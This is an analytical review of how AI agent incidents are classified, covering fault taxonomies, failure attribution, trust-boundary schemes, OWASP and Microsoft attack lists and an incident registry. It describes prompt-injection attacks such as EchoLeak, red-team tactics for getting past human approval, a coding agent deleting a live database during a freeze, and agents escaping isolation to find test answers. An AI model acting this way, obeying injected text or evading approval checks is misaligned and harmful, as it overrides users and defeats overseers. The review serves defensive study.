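The strongest rule connects failed installations to dependency drift. Dependency drift was the root cause of 26 of the 28 faults in which users could not install the software, a confidence of 0.93. It accounts for only 22% of root causes overall, so a failed installation is strong evidence of it. In one case, the agent framework crewAI would not install on Windows because it relied on a library that does not support Windows. The label is also useful for prevention, because developers can avoid many such failures, whichever library changes next, by specifying exact library versions and testing installation on every platform they support.

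Another chain starts with exceptions, the signals a program raises when an operation fails. Two thirds of the "exception handling failures" showed up as "unhandled exceptions", and 42% of the unhandled exceptions had "error propagation failures" as their root cause. In Netflix's Metaflow, for example, an exception passed up through the program uncaught and crashed it.

This chain is much less helpful because its three labels mean nearly the same thing: the program failed to handle an error, an unhandled error appeared, and the root cause was that the program did not pass errors on properly. A developer would still need to know which operation failed and which component should have handled the error. The fault-to-symptom rule with the highest confidence (0.77) has the same problem, since it links "UI rendering defects" to "user interface errors". High confidence can come from overlapping definitions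 as well as from a real connection. Shah and colleagues treat the rules as patterns of co-occurrence and do not claim that they show causation.

The rule closest to the incidents in the news concerns "agent behaviour anomalies", such as repeating steps, losing the context of a conversation or ignoring an assigned role. Half of the 24 faults of this kind came from "state management complexity", meaning trouble with the information an agent stores about its progress. A developer can start by checking state management, but the cause will be elsewhere half the time.

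### What the developers thought

Shah and colleagues then surveyed 145 developers, fewer than half of whom had worked with agents for a year or more. The developers rated the relevance of the fault types at 3.97 out of 5 on average, and 122 said that the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. The ratings are evidence that the faults are familiar to developers, but they cannot show that the coders assigned the right cause to each fault.

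Developers pointed out kinds of failure that have no separate category in the taxonomy. One wrote that many failures are "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Others described agents that misunderstand each other's messages, or work that stalls because the system never requests the human approval it needs.

Such gaps are hard to avoid when the evidence comes from bug reports, because people file those when software does not work as designed. An agent with valid credentials can delete a database while every component works as designed, and the framework's developers might never hear of it. The study does have an advantage over press reports, since it kept only resolved faults and almost every label therefore has a known repair behind it.

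### Traces of agents at work

A trace shows what an agent did even when no component is broken. The best-known taxonomy based on traces is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which covers systems in which several agents share a task. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues analysed more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks for MAST. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories: flaws in the system's specification and design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

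In MAST, a failure means that the system did not complete its task, so most MAST failures would not count as incidents. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 of the traces agreed closely (kappa of 0.88), but those traces are a tiny part of the collection. MAST also has a language-model judge for labelling traces in bulk, and good agreement among humans does not guarantee that the judge's labels are right.

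A single trace often shows several failure modes. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applied MAST to 310 traces of agents doing IT work, such as investigating outages. Traces from Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes each. A developer can therefore use MAST to identify what went wrong, but still has to work out which of the problems caused the task to fail. MAST is also of limited use before anything has failed. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, a developer cannot tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 modes the system is most likely to show.

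### Finding the step at fault

Automated failure attribution tries to identify the exact point in a trace where things went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's mistaken action as a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct one would have made the failed run succeed. The steps before the replaced action stay the same, and the later steps change in response. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause.

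The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer questions, many of which required searching the web. Algorithms designed 126 of the systems, and people designed the other, Magentic-One, which has five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive error in each attempt, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. They discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so some of the errors recorded as decisive were settled by negotiation.

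Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model, mainly GPT-4o, to find the same errors. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step.

These two figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent, but averaged the same way, it found the right step only 8.7% of the time, worse than the 11.6% expected from choosing at random. Reading the log step by step produced the 14.2% figure, barely better than chance. Accuracy also fell as the logs grew longer. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at finding the step.

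The methods did better when the requirements were looser. On Magentic-One's logs, the method that reads the whole log at once came within five steps of the right answer 43% of the time, which would save an investigator some reading. All three methods also correctly identified a web-browsing agent as the cause of the most failures across the whole set of logs. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use that result even though many of the individual answers were wrong.

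Zhang and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the reasoning models of the time, and found no consistent improvement. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what an investigator could expect today. The task has changed less, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still defines it as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. It scores the step and the agent separately.

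The main limitation is that the answer always has to be an agent and a step, which a stronger model would not change. For the Replit deletion, a correct answer would name the coding agent and some step at or before the deletion. It could not be "the database accepted the command", because the database is not one of the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same objection, that an agent is "sometimes the wrong causal unit". In its example, a system retrieves outdated information and produces a plausible but wrong plan, a second agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a checker notices the problem too late. Blaming the agent that made the plan would leave the outdated information in place.

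*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends ruling out the test and the environment before blaming any agent, since a broken software package or a missing permission can make a correct action look wrong. An investigator can do this by rerunning the same work with one controlled change. If the failure disappears when only the environment changes, the environment is probably the cause. Rerunning takes more effort than having a model read the log, but it tests the explanation rather than only judging its plausibility.

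Automated judges are more promising when they only have to choose a category. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the best of four judges reached a kappa of 0.76 against human labels. The system it describes still stores the judge's proposal separately from the attribution a person has signed. When the evidence fits several causes, the correct verdict is "unresolved". Adding judges does not necessarily help, presumably because similar models make similar mistakes.

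### When a cause label points to a repair

The three recurring incidents could be coded by cause as follows:

| Incident | MIT causal labels | Technical cause |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Copilot read an outsider's instructions alongside internal files and had a way to send data out |
| Replit deletion | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | The coding agent could delete live data during a freeze that did not technically block it |
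| Hugging Face break-in | AI, intentional, pre-deployment | Agents looked for test solutions online and found a way around their isolation controls |

Some of the MIT labels are debatable. The break-in happened during an internal test but affected another company's live systems. People assigning the labels could also disagree about whether an agent that breaks in to find test answers "intends" the harm. Settling these disagreements would not help prevent another break-in. The last column is more useful because it lists conditions that somebody could change.

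A cause label points to a repair when it names a contributing factor of this kind. A label that a coder could have written from the headline alone probably only renames the symptom. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* lists nine categories of failure, and some pass this test better than others. "Invalid invocation" covers tool calls with missing or malformed arguments. An engineer can catch the whole class by checking the format of every call before it runs. "Plan adherence failure" means that the agent skipped required steps or took unplanned actions. It fits the Replit deletion but adds nothing to the headline that an agent deleted a database during a freeze. The obvious response is to repeat the instruction more firmly, but the agent may still not follow it.

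"Prompt injection" falls somewhere in between. The label rules out many other explanations, but an engineer who stops there may only add a filter, as in the invoice example. The table gives the cause one step earlier in the chain of causes, where a fix is more durable.

Tracing an incident to a deeper cause doesn't always help. A deeper explanation of EchoLeak is that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, but a company that only uses Copilot can't fix that. The right depth depends on who will read the label. The customer can limit which files Copilot reads, Microsoft can redesign the scaffolding, and a model developer can change the training. Human-factors categories cover why a manager approved the product.

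Symptom labels are still worth recording because, like the attribution methods in Who&When, they can be more useful across many incidents than for a particular one. If "plan adherence failure" became twice as common after a company switched to a new model, its engineers would have good reason to suspect the model.

Assigning a failure to a single component causes problems even when the evidence is good. Shah and colleagues found that failures often begin where components meet, because each component can change without the other. If a model writes a date as text and a tool requires a number, a coder could reasonably attribute the failure to either one, and changing either would fix that bug. Checking the data that passes between them would also catch later mismatches introduced by either side.

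## Classifying by the boundary that failed

A boundary-based scheme classifies incidents by the points where components meet, so coders don't have to decide which of two mismatched components to blame. They look at what passed between the components and whether the receiving one should have trusted it. Software engineers looked for weaknesses this way long before language models existed.

### Trust boundaries and the confused deputy

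Threat modelling means searching a system's design for weaknesses. Engineers usually draw a diagram of the processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data that flows between them. In the method that Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* describes, they also draw the trust boundaries. Microsoft's training page *Trust boundary* gives firewalls, connections to third-party services and administrator-only areas as examples, and says that attackers target such places most.

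A program at a trust boundary can do damage even if its code has no bug. The standard example is the "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had to save usage statistics there, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records with the debugging output.

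Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse the billing file's name, but this payload-specific patch would not protect the other sensitive files in SYSX, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever the company added another. The compiler could instead refuse every file in SYSX, but some users might have good reasons to write there.

According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to keep them apart. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company gave the compiler the extra permission, so someone looking for a faulty line in the compiler would not have found one.

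Hardy's solution is the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to that file. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to supply for it. The fix is durable because it protects every sensitive file without a list of their names.

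The assistant that forwarded invoices to a stranger was also a confused deputy, because it used its own access to the invoices on behalf of someone who had none. Capabilities are harder to apply here because the compiler's code always used each one for its intended purpose, while how a language model uses them is determined only as it runs. If the assistant holds capabilities for both the invoices and outgoing mail, a malicious email can still cause it to send the invoices out. To prevent this, engineers would have to withhold one of the two capabilities while the assistant reads text from outsiders.

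### Five boundaries in an agent

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey from July 2026, sort research on agent security by five boundaries:

| Boundary | What should hold | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| User–agent | A user's input remains a request or data, below the developer's instructions | A user talks the agent out of its developer's rules |
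| Agent–tool | Tools extend what the agent can do without steering its decisions | A tool returns hidden instructions and the agent follows them |
| Agent–execution | The system can check, delay or block a decision before it takes effect | Code that the agent generated reads stored credentials |
| Agent–agent | One agent's message does not control another agent | A deceived agent passes malicious instructions to its peers |
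| System–environment | Web pages, emails and documents remain observations | Text on a web page redirects the agent |

Information has to cross these boundaries for an agent to be of any use, so Jing and colleagues do not count a crossing as a failure in itself. They give each interface *i* a contract:

Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ)

The contract's four terms limit how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds those limits. For example, an agent can read an email without violating isolation, but the email's text breaks the contract if it gains the authority to direct the agent.

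To classify an incident, a coder lists in order the transfers that led to it and finds the first one that broke its contract. The interface that transfer crossed is the primary boundary. Any later boundary failure counts as propagation.

An agent might read a web page on Monday, save a line from it to memory and act on that line on Friday. Someone classifying the incident from Friday's log alone would probably choose the agent–execution boundary. Tracing the line back to Monday shows that the failure began at the system–environment boundary, where a stranger's text became a trusted note. Blocking only Friday's action would leave the note in memory, where it could mislead the agent again.

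Unlike in automated failure attribution, the answer here is an interface, so "the database accepted the command" becomes a possible finding.

Jing and colleagues describe two common ways for failures to spread. In one, a user's input overrides the agent's instructions, steers its choice of tools and then causes an unsafe action. In the other, a web page, a retrieved passage or a poisoned memory enters from the environment and affects tool calls or messages to other agents. Those agents may forward the result or store it for later use. Strong protection at one interface therefore does not make the whole system safe.

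### When the checks pass anyway

Most systems check what crosses their boundaries, but harmful input often passes. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, study cases in which harmful input passed even though the check worked as its designers intended.

They use A for the artifact that crosses the boundary, such as a message, an access token or a software update. Φ(A) is the set of facts that the check establishes about A. R(A) is the set of things that must be true of A for the receiver to process it safely. A trust boundary semantic gap exists if A passes the check and

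Φ(A) ⊭ R(A)

The symbol ⊭ means "does not entail", so everything in Φ(A) can be true while something in R(A) is false. A missing or broken check is a different kind of failure, so Kim and colleagues excluded the 6 of their 81 candidate incidents that involved one.

Suppose an outsider emails a company whose agent reads incoming mail. The mail server confirms that the message comes from the domain it names, has a valid format and contains no known malware. These facts make up Φ(A). Because the agent can open internal files and send messages, R(A) includes the requirement that the email's text will not make the agent do something its user never asked for. The server's checks don't establish this, so there is a gap.

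Kim and colleagues sort gaps into four dimensions and counted how many of the remaining 75 incidents involved each one:

| Dimension | What the check leaves open | Incidents | Example with an email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the actor is someone the receiver means to trust | 64 | The sender's domain is genuine, but the sender has no authority over the agent |
| Spatial | Where the artifact can reach or have effects | 62 | A correctly formed link leads to an attacker's server |
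| Temporal | Whether a fact is still true when the receiver relies on it | 40 | The agent acts on an approval that a manager has since withdrawn |
| Interpretation | Whether the artifact causes only the intended behaviour | 59 | The agent treats a sentence in the email as an instruction |

The 75 incidents date from 2014 to 2025 and come from general software, such as operating systems, cloud services and network equipment, so the counts don't show how often each gap occurs in agents. The counts add up to 225, an average of three dimensions per incident. Labels that common do little to distinguish incidents, so the dimensions are more useful as a checklist for examining a single boundary.

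A confused deputy, for example, can involve two boundaries. Kim and colleagues classify it under Identity if the missing assurance is about who is asking, and under Spatial if it is about how far the action reaches.

The notation also helps explain why some repairs last. A filter for one malicious phrase adds a single fact to Φ(A) but leaves a gap between Φ(A) and R(A). Kim and colleagues describe controls as ways to bring what the check establishes closer to what the receiver needs. With an agent, it is often easier to reduce R(A) instead, as blocking the invoice assistant's outbound channels does.

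### Where to put the repair

Kim and colleagues recommend fixing a gap at the boundary where it began. Their main case is the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-monitoring software. Attackers changed the company's build process, and in 2020 about 18,000 organisations installed updates containing a backdoor. Customers who checked the signature found it valid because SolarWinds itself had signed the altered program.

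Kim and colleagues used public reports to trace the gap to the build server's output. A valid signature did not establish that the program came from the intended source code, so customers could not have detected the problem by checking the signature. Requiring proof of that link before signing would have blocked the attack path.

This advice is less helpful for an agent that reads email. The earliest violated boundary is system–environment, but no check at the inbox can reliably establish that a text will not influence a language model. Blocking outbound channels works at the later agent–execution boundary instead. An incident record should therefore keep the whole path, since the first boundary to fail may not be the one that engineers can best defend. (Enforcing any of these boundaries can also make an agent less useful.)

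### Lists of attacks

Security teams more often classify agent failures by the attack or mechanism involved. Microsoft published such a taxonomy in April 2025. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, started with failures from its own tests, then refined the list with colleagues and outside practitioners.

The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which often harm users or society. It also separates "novel" failures, which occur only in agents, from "existing" ones that agents make more likely or more serious.

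By June 2026 the team had added seven categories, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's final goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions, and the agent in charge does not verify them.
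- **Computer-use visual attack:** an image or screen element that looks harmless to people contains instructions for the agent.
- **Session context contamination:** data introduced early in a session biases the agent's later reasoning.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
- **Capability and architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals details of its tools, memory or approval rules that help an attacker.

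Microsoft gives four reasons for the update. Open-source agent frameworks had spread quickly, especially OpenClaw, which launched in January 2026. MCP had become the usual way to connect models to tools, and researchers had published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Agents that operate graphical interfaces had moved from research into production. The red team also had a year of results from testing real agents, some of which contradicted its earlier predictions.

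The best-known list comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. Giskard (2025), a vendor's guide, gives the ten categories:

1. Agent Goal Hijack
2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation
3. Identity and Privilege Abuse
4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
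5. Unexpected Code Execution
6. Memory and Context Poisoning
7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
8. Cascading Failures
9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
10. Rogue Agents

These categories describe different aspects of an incident. "Agent Goal Hijack" describes what happens to the agent's objective, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" where a bad component came from, and "Cascading Failures" how the trouble spreads. One incident can easily fit all three. "Agent Goal Hijack" also covers several boundaries. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) includes hijacking through documents, emails, tool outputs and messages from other agents under this category. Jing and colleagues would divide these routes among three boundaries.

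Overlap between the categories matters more when people use them to code incidents, as the Agent Incident Registry does, than when builders and defenders use the list for its main purpose, as a starting point for reducing risk.

The list does allow for accidents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes of tool misuse, and neither requires an attacker. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, another vendor's guide, names the Replit deletion and EchoLeak among the real incidents behind the list.

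### More stable, or only coarser?

Lists of attacks change as attackers and products change. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. Such changes help a security team decide what to work on next, but they make it harder to compare incidents across years.

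Boundaries depend on how a system is put together, so they should change less often. All seven of Microsoft's additions fit somewhere in the five-boundary scheme:

- Supply chain compromise and plugin abuse usually begin at agent–tool, trust escalation at agent–agent and visual attacks at system–environment.
- The boundary for goal hijacking or session contamination depends on who supplied the misleading text.
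- Disclosure fits least neatly, although Jing and colleagues do discuss leaks of hidden instructions under user–agent.

This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Jing and colleagues covered work available through June 2026, so they already knew about most of these attacks when they chose their boundaries. A fairer test would be whether attacks from the next few years also fit those boundaries.

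Researchers also disagree about how many boundaries there are. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use seven in *Clawed and Dangerous*, including one between an agent's memory and its future sessions and another between an organisation and its software suppliers. Jing and colleagues include neither, and treat a poisoned memory as something that can enter from the environment. The two schemes would therefore give different counts of "environment" failures.

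Boundary categories are coarser than the specific names a red team needs to know what to try. Microsoft's testers found that human approval was the safeguard they could get past most consistently. Sometimes they wore reviewers down with repeated requests, and sometimes they split a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. Both are failures at the agent–execution boundary, but the first is remedied by making fewer and better-chosen requests, and the second by showing the reviewer the combined effect of the steps.

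Even so, the idea of a boundary failure has remained useful. Hardy's account of the compiler at Tymshare in the 1970s also describes the invoice assistant accurately. A sensible compromise is to count incidents by boundary over the years and record the attack's name as a subcategory, so that names can change without making older records useless.

### The three incidents, coded by boundary

| Incident | First boundary to fail | What exceeded its contract |
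|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | System–environment | An outsider's email gained the authority to direct Copilot |
| Replit deletion | Agent–execution | A deletion command reached live data with nothing to block it during the freeze |
| Hugging Face break-in | Agent–execution | The agents' actions reached outside systems despite the isolation controls |

Classifying EchoLeak by the boundary that failed gives it a much more useful label than classifying it by harm. The label does not depend on whether there was a victim, and it points an engineer to the mixing of outside text with internal files.

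The Replit deletion and the Hugging Face break-in share a label, as they did when classified by harm. This time the label suggests a common approach, which is to put a control between the model's decisions and their effects, but it doesn't identify which control to use. Replit needed a database that blocked deletions, and OpenAI needed isolation that its agents could not get around.

Kim and colleagues' test classifies the Replit incident more specifically. If the database found the agent's credentials valid, that confirmed who was connecting, but not that changes were allowed at that moment. This is a Temporal gap, and one repair is to suspend write access automatically when a freeze begins.

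The break-in may fall outside the test. Cross (2026) reports in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* that the agents found and shared an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. If that flaw was a bug in the boundary's own check, Kim and colleagues would class it as an implementation flaw.

### Failures without an attacker

Most of the research behind these schemes concerns attacks, but nobody attacked Replit, and Cross notes that the Hugging Face break-in involved no human attacker. One could therefore object that boundary categories suit only security incidents.

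Jing and colleagues' formal rule answers part of this objection because it does not mention an attacker. A transfer breaks its contract whether the cause is malice, a misunderstanding or a bug, and their examples of violations include unchecked outside effects.

The rule needs a contract, but many companies have never written down what their agents may do. A coder then has to infer the contract after the incident, when it is tempting to conclude that whatever caused the harm was forbidden.

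Some failures break no contract. An agent with permission to issue refunds of up to $100 might misread the returns policy and send $90 each to thousands of customers who were owed nothing. Every payment would be within its authority. A coder could say that the contract should have limited the total, and adding that limit would be a good repair, but the missing limit is a flaw in the contract rather than a violation of it. The misreading itself needs a cause-based label.

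### Disputes over which boundary came first

Where a boundary lies can depend on the point of view. Shostack + Friends, a threat-modelling blog, gives the example of a server with several clients that do not trust one another. From each client's point of view, there is a boundary between itself and the other clients, but that distinction may or may not matter to the server.

Agents have similar ambiguities. If a search tool returns a web page with hidden instructions, the failure could belong to the agent–tool boundary, because the text arrived as tool output, or to the system–environment boundary, because it came from a web page. Jing and colleagues discuss hidden instructions under both headings. An investigator can decide by checking whether the tool worked properly. If it returned the page unchanged, the failure began in the environment, and if someone had tampered with the tool, it began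 at the agent–tool boundary. This works only if the investigator can see both what the tool received and what it returned.

Jing and colleagues acknowledge that finding the first boundary takes judgement. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, gives some idea of how much coders might disagree. Two coders independently extracted attacks from 98 sources and sorted them into eight classes by decisive mechanism. They agreed on the class of 79% of the 159 attacks that both had recorded and classified (kappa of 0.75), which is good for a judgement of this kind.

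However, the coders found 367 different attacks in total and had only 164 in common. They agreed much more on how to classify an attack than on what counted as one. Tracing an incident through several boundaries raises a similar problem, because the result depends on where the coder starts the path and how finely they divide it.

### Several boundaries at once

Chen and colleagues point out that one attack may cross several boundaries in sequence, which a single label would not show. They therefore treat the boundary as one of six dimensions, with others such as the type of failure, the resources at risk and where a defence operates.

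Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, combine four dimensions in a scheme based on 66 studies:

𝒯 = ⟨𝒮, ℬ, 𝒫, 𝒜⟩

𝒮 is the part of the system affected, ℬ is the boundary involved, 𝒫 is the security property violated, and 𝒜 is the set of agent architectures in which researchers have tested the threat. Each can have several labels. For EchoLeak, a coder could enter "reasoning and planning" for 𝒮, "agent–environment" for ℬ and "confidentiality" for 𝒫. This records the entry point separately from the damage, which a harm label or a boundary label alone would not do.

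The disadvantage of Baek and colleagues' labels is that they do not show order or cause. Suppose an email corrupts an agent's memory, which later makes the agent misuse a tool. In another incident, a malicious tool corrupts the memory, which later makes the agent send a harmful email. Both incidents could have the same set of labels, although the repairs would start in different places.

Truong-Le and colleagues give each attack one primary class, but they preserve part of the order of events by separately recording where the attacker inserted the harmful content and what later activated it. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval in their final dataset, 31 activated only when the agent retrieved or recalled the poisoned material. An engineer can see from such a record that there are two separate chances to stop an attack, by checking inputs when they arrive and by checking memories when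 the agent recalls them.

Every added dimension also gives coders something else to disagree about. Truong-Le's coders agreed only 41% of the time on which part of a system each safeguard acts on, which directly affects the choice of repair.

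## Two catalogues of agent incidents

Disagreements between coders matter most when someone adds up their labels. Two research groups added up labels in the autumn of 2026, each for several hundred incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues how agents fail, so that people who design security tests can check what their tests leave out. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by what went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

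### From 602 leads to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidate events. To find events reported more than once, they linked candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation or a similar title, and a curator reviewed every proposed link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026.

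Every record needs at least one source that the team retrieved, and a word-for-word quotation from it that establishes the event or vulnerability. Fifty-two leads failed this test, and the team left them out of all statistics. The rule guarantees only that someone made the claim. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation does not confirm every detail in the source.

The registry counts records, each of which can stand for one event, one attack campaign, one coordinated advisory or one distinct vulnerability. A campaign that spread hundreds of malicious plugins therefore counts once, as does a single deleted database. If attackers later exploit a vulnerability already in the registry, the attack gets its own record only if it has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. Under a rule like this, the Hugging Face break-in should have one record, but the OECD's monitor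 opened at least four.

### Four separate questions

The registry has separate fields for an event's causal role, route of disclosure, mechanism and outcome. Under causal role, which means what the AI did, the agent itself acted in 380 records, someone targeted the AI in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. In the remaining two, someone only elicited a response from it.

The route of disclosure is how the event became public:

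| Route | What it covers | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | An attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | An event that no adversary triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | A flaw that someone reported in a released product | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | An attack that researchers carried out to show it was possible | 86 | 3 |

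The registry records the outcome as "realised" harm only if a real party suffered a real consequence. The Replit deletion qualifies, but EchoLeak does not. The outcome usually matches the route, but the curators recorded realised harm for one research demonstration because attacker-controlled code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

The mechanism fields record the part of the system involved, what triggered the event, any safeguards and the agent's autonomy. Coders judge autonomy by what the agent did in the event, not by how its vendor advertises it. They classed Copilot in EchoLeak as an "assistant" because it retrieved the malicious email while answering a user. They classed Replit's agent as "semi-autonomous" because it was working on a task a user had given it but issued several consequential commands without approval for each.

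### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Harm occurred in 81 of them, or 24%. We cannot infer from this how often agents cause harm, because the registry has no count of the occasions on which an agent could have failed.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data their tools returned. An agent based on GPT-4 obeyed in 24% of the valid test runs. This matches the earlier figure by coincidence, but it is a failure rate, though only for an old model under those particular tests.

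In the registry, 24% of records involve realised harm, but this share mostly reflects who publishes. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records, and only three of those involved realised harm, compared with 78 of the other 94. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to about 19%, though agents would be no safer.

A few prolific sources also strongly affect the share. The independent research site Embrace The Red supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realised harm. Without that site the share would be 31%, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40%. Kumar and colleagues present these figures as a test of how much the result depends on its sources, not as corrected estimates.

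### Harm and autonomy

The share of records with realised harm rises steeply with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. It would be natural to conclude that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. However, the way events became public changes with autonomy too:

| Level of autonomy | Attacks in the wild and safety failures (336 records) | Realised harm, raw (336 records) | Realised harm, same mix of routes (336 records) | Realised harm, same mix of routes (all 487 records) |
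|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 7 of 83 (8%) | 23% | 42% |
| Copilot that needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 28% | 41% |
| Semi-autonomous | 52 of 169 (31%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 22% | 34% |
| Fully autonomous | 33 of 59 (56%) | 32 of 59 (54%) | 32% | 45% |

Most records about assistants come from researchers who found a flaw, while most records about fully autonomous agents come from events in the field. Direct standardisation removes this difference by giving every level of autonomy the same mix of routes:

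standardised share = Σᵣ wᵣ × pᵣ

For a given level, pᵣ is the share of records from route *r* in which harm occurred. The weight wᵣ is that route's share of all records, so it is the same for every level. For fully autonomous agents in the 336 records, harm occurred in 17 of 17 events in the wild, 13 of 16 safety failures, 1 of 20 responsible disclosures and 1 of 6 demonstrations. Weighting these four shares by 17%, 11%, 49% and 23% respectively gives a standardised share of 32%.

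Kumar and colleagues report standardised shares only for the full catalogue: 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. These are not directly comparable with the raw 8%, 8%, 24% and 54%, because the full catalogue also includes physical systems such as vehicles, attacks on AI systems, and cases in which a person acted on an AI's output. Applying the same method to the published counts for the 336 records gives a fairer comparison of 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%, and most of the steep rise disappears.

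The adjusted figures are fragile. The 28% for copilots that need approval depends on one event in the wild and one safety failure, both harmful. If the event in the wild had been harmless, the figure would have been 11%.

Holding the route constant could also hide a real effect. If autonomous agents do cause more accidents, they will produce more safety-failure records, and standardisation removes that difference. Kumar and colleagues accordingly say that their adjustment is not causal. The registry therefore can't show whether requiring approval makes an agent safer.

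### Accidents that an attack benchmark leaves out

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent combines 17 user requests with 62 malicious instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The agent fails if it books one.

Kumar and colleagues matched these cases to the registry's 12 parts of agent systems. The cases covered only three: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). All 1,054 involve an attacker. The registry has 92 records that involve no attacker, and harm occurred in 87 of them. These records include cases where agents ran destructive commands or published something without being told to. An agent that passes every InjecAgent test could therefore still delete a live database during a freeze.

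Counting all 92 records overstates the gap for agents based on language models, because 44 of them concern physical systems that do not use generative AI. A generative system acted in 336 records, and 38 of those are safety failures. That is still a substantial group for a benchmark to miss, although Zhan and colleagues designed InjecAgent to test prompt injection and did not present it as a test for accidents.

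*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers part of this gap. It gave coding agents 150 harmless requests and checked whether they finished each task and whether they did a particular kind of damage along the way. One request was for a script that would merge one file into another without adding the same text again if run twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to touch. Agents running on models such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without doing the damage. These figures do not describe ordinary use either, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which an earlier agent had caused harm.

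### How far to trust the registry's labels

One curator assigned or settled the registry's initial labels. A second person then checked all 487 records but could see those labels, so the check could catch mistakes but couldn't measure whether two people would independently agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no kappa. They marked 113 records in which the causal role was debatable. Under the current labels, harm occurred in 33% of the records in which an agent acted, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable cases are resolved.

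Missing information is a bigger problem for anyone choosing a fix. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether any safeguard worked, and the level of access the agent's tools had is unknown in all 487. An engineer can use the registry to find earlier cases of an agent running destructive commands, but usually can't tell from it whether a safeguard failed or never existed.

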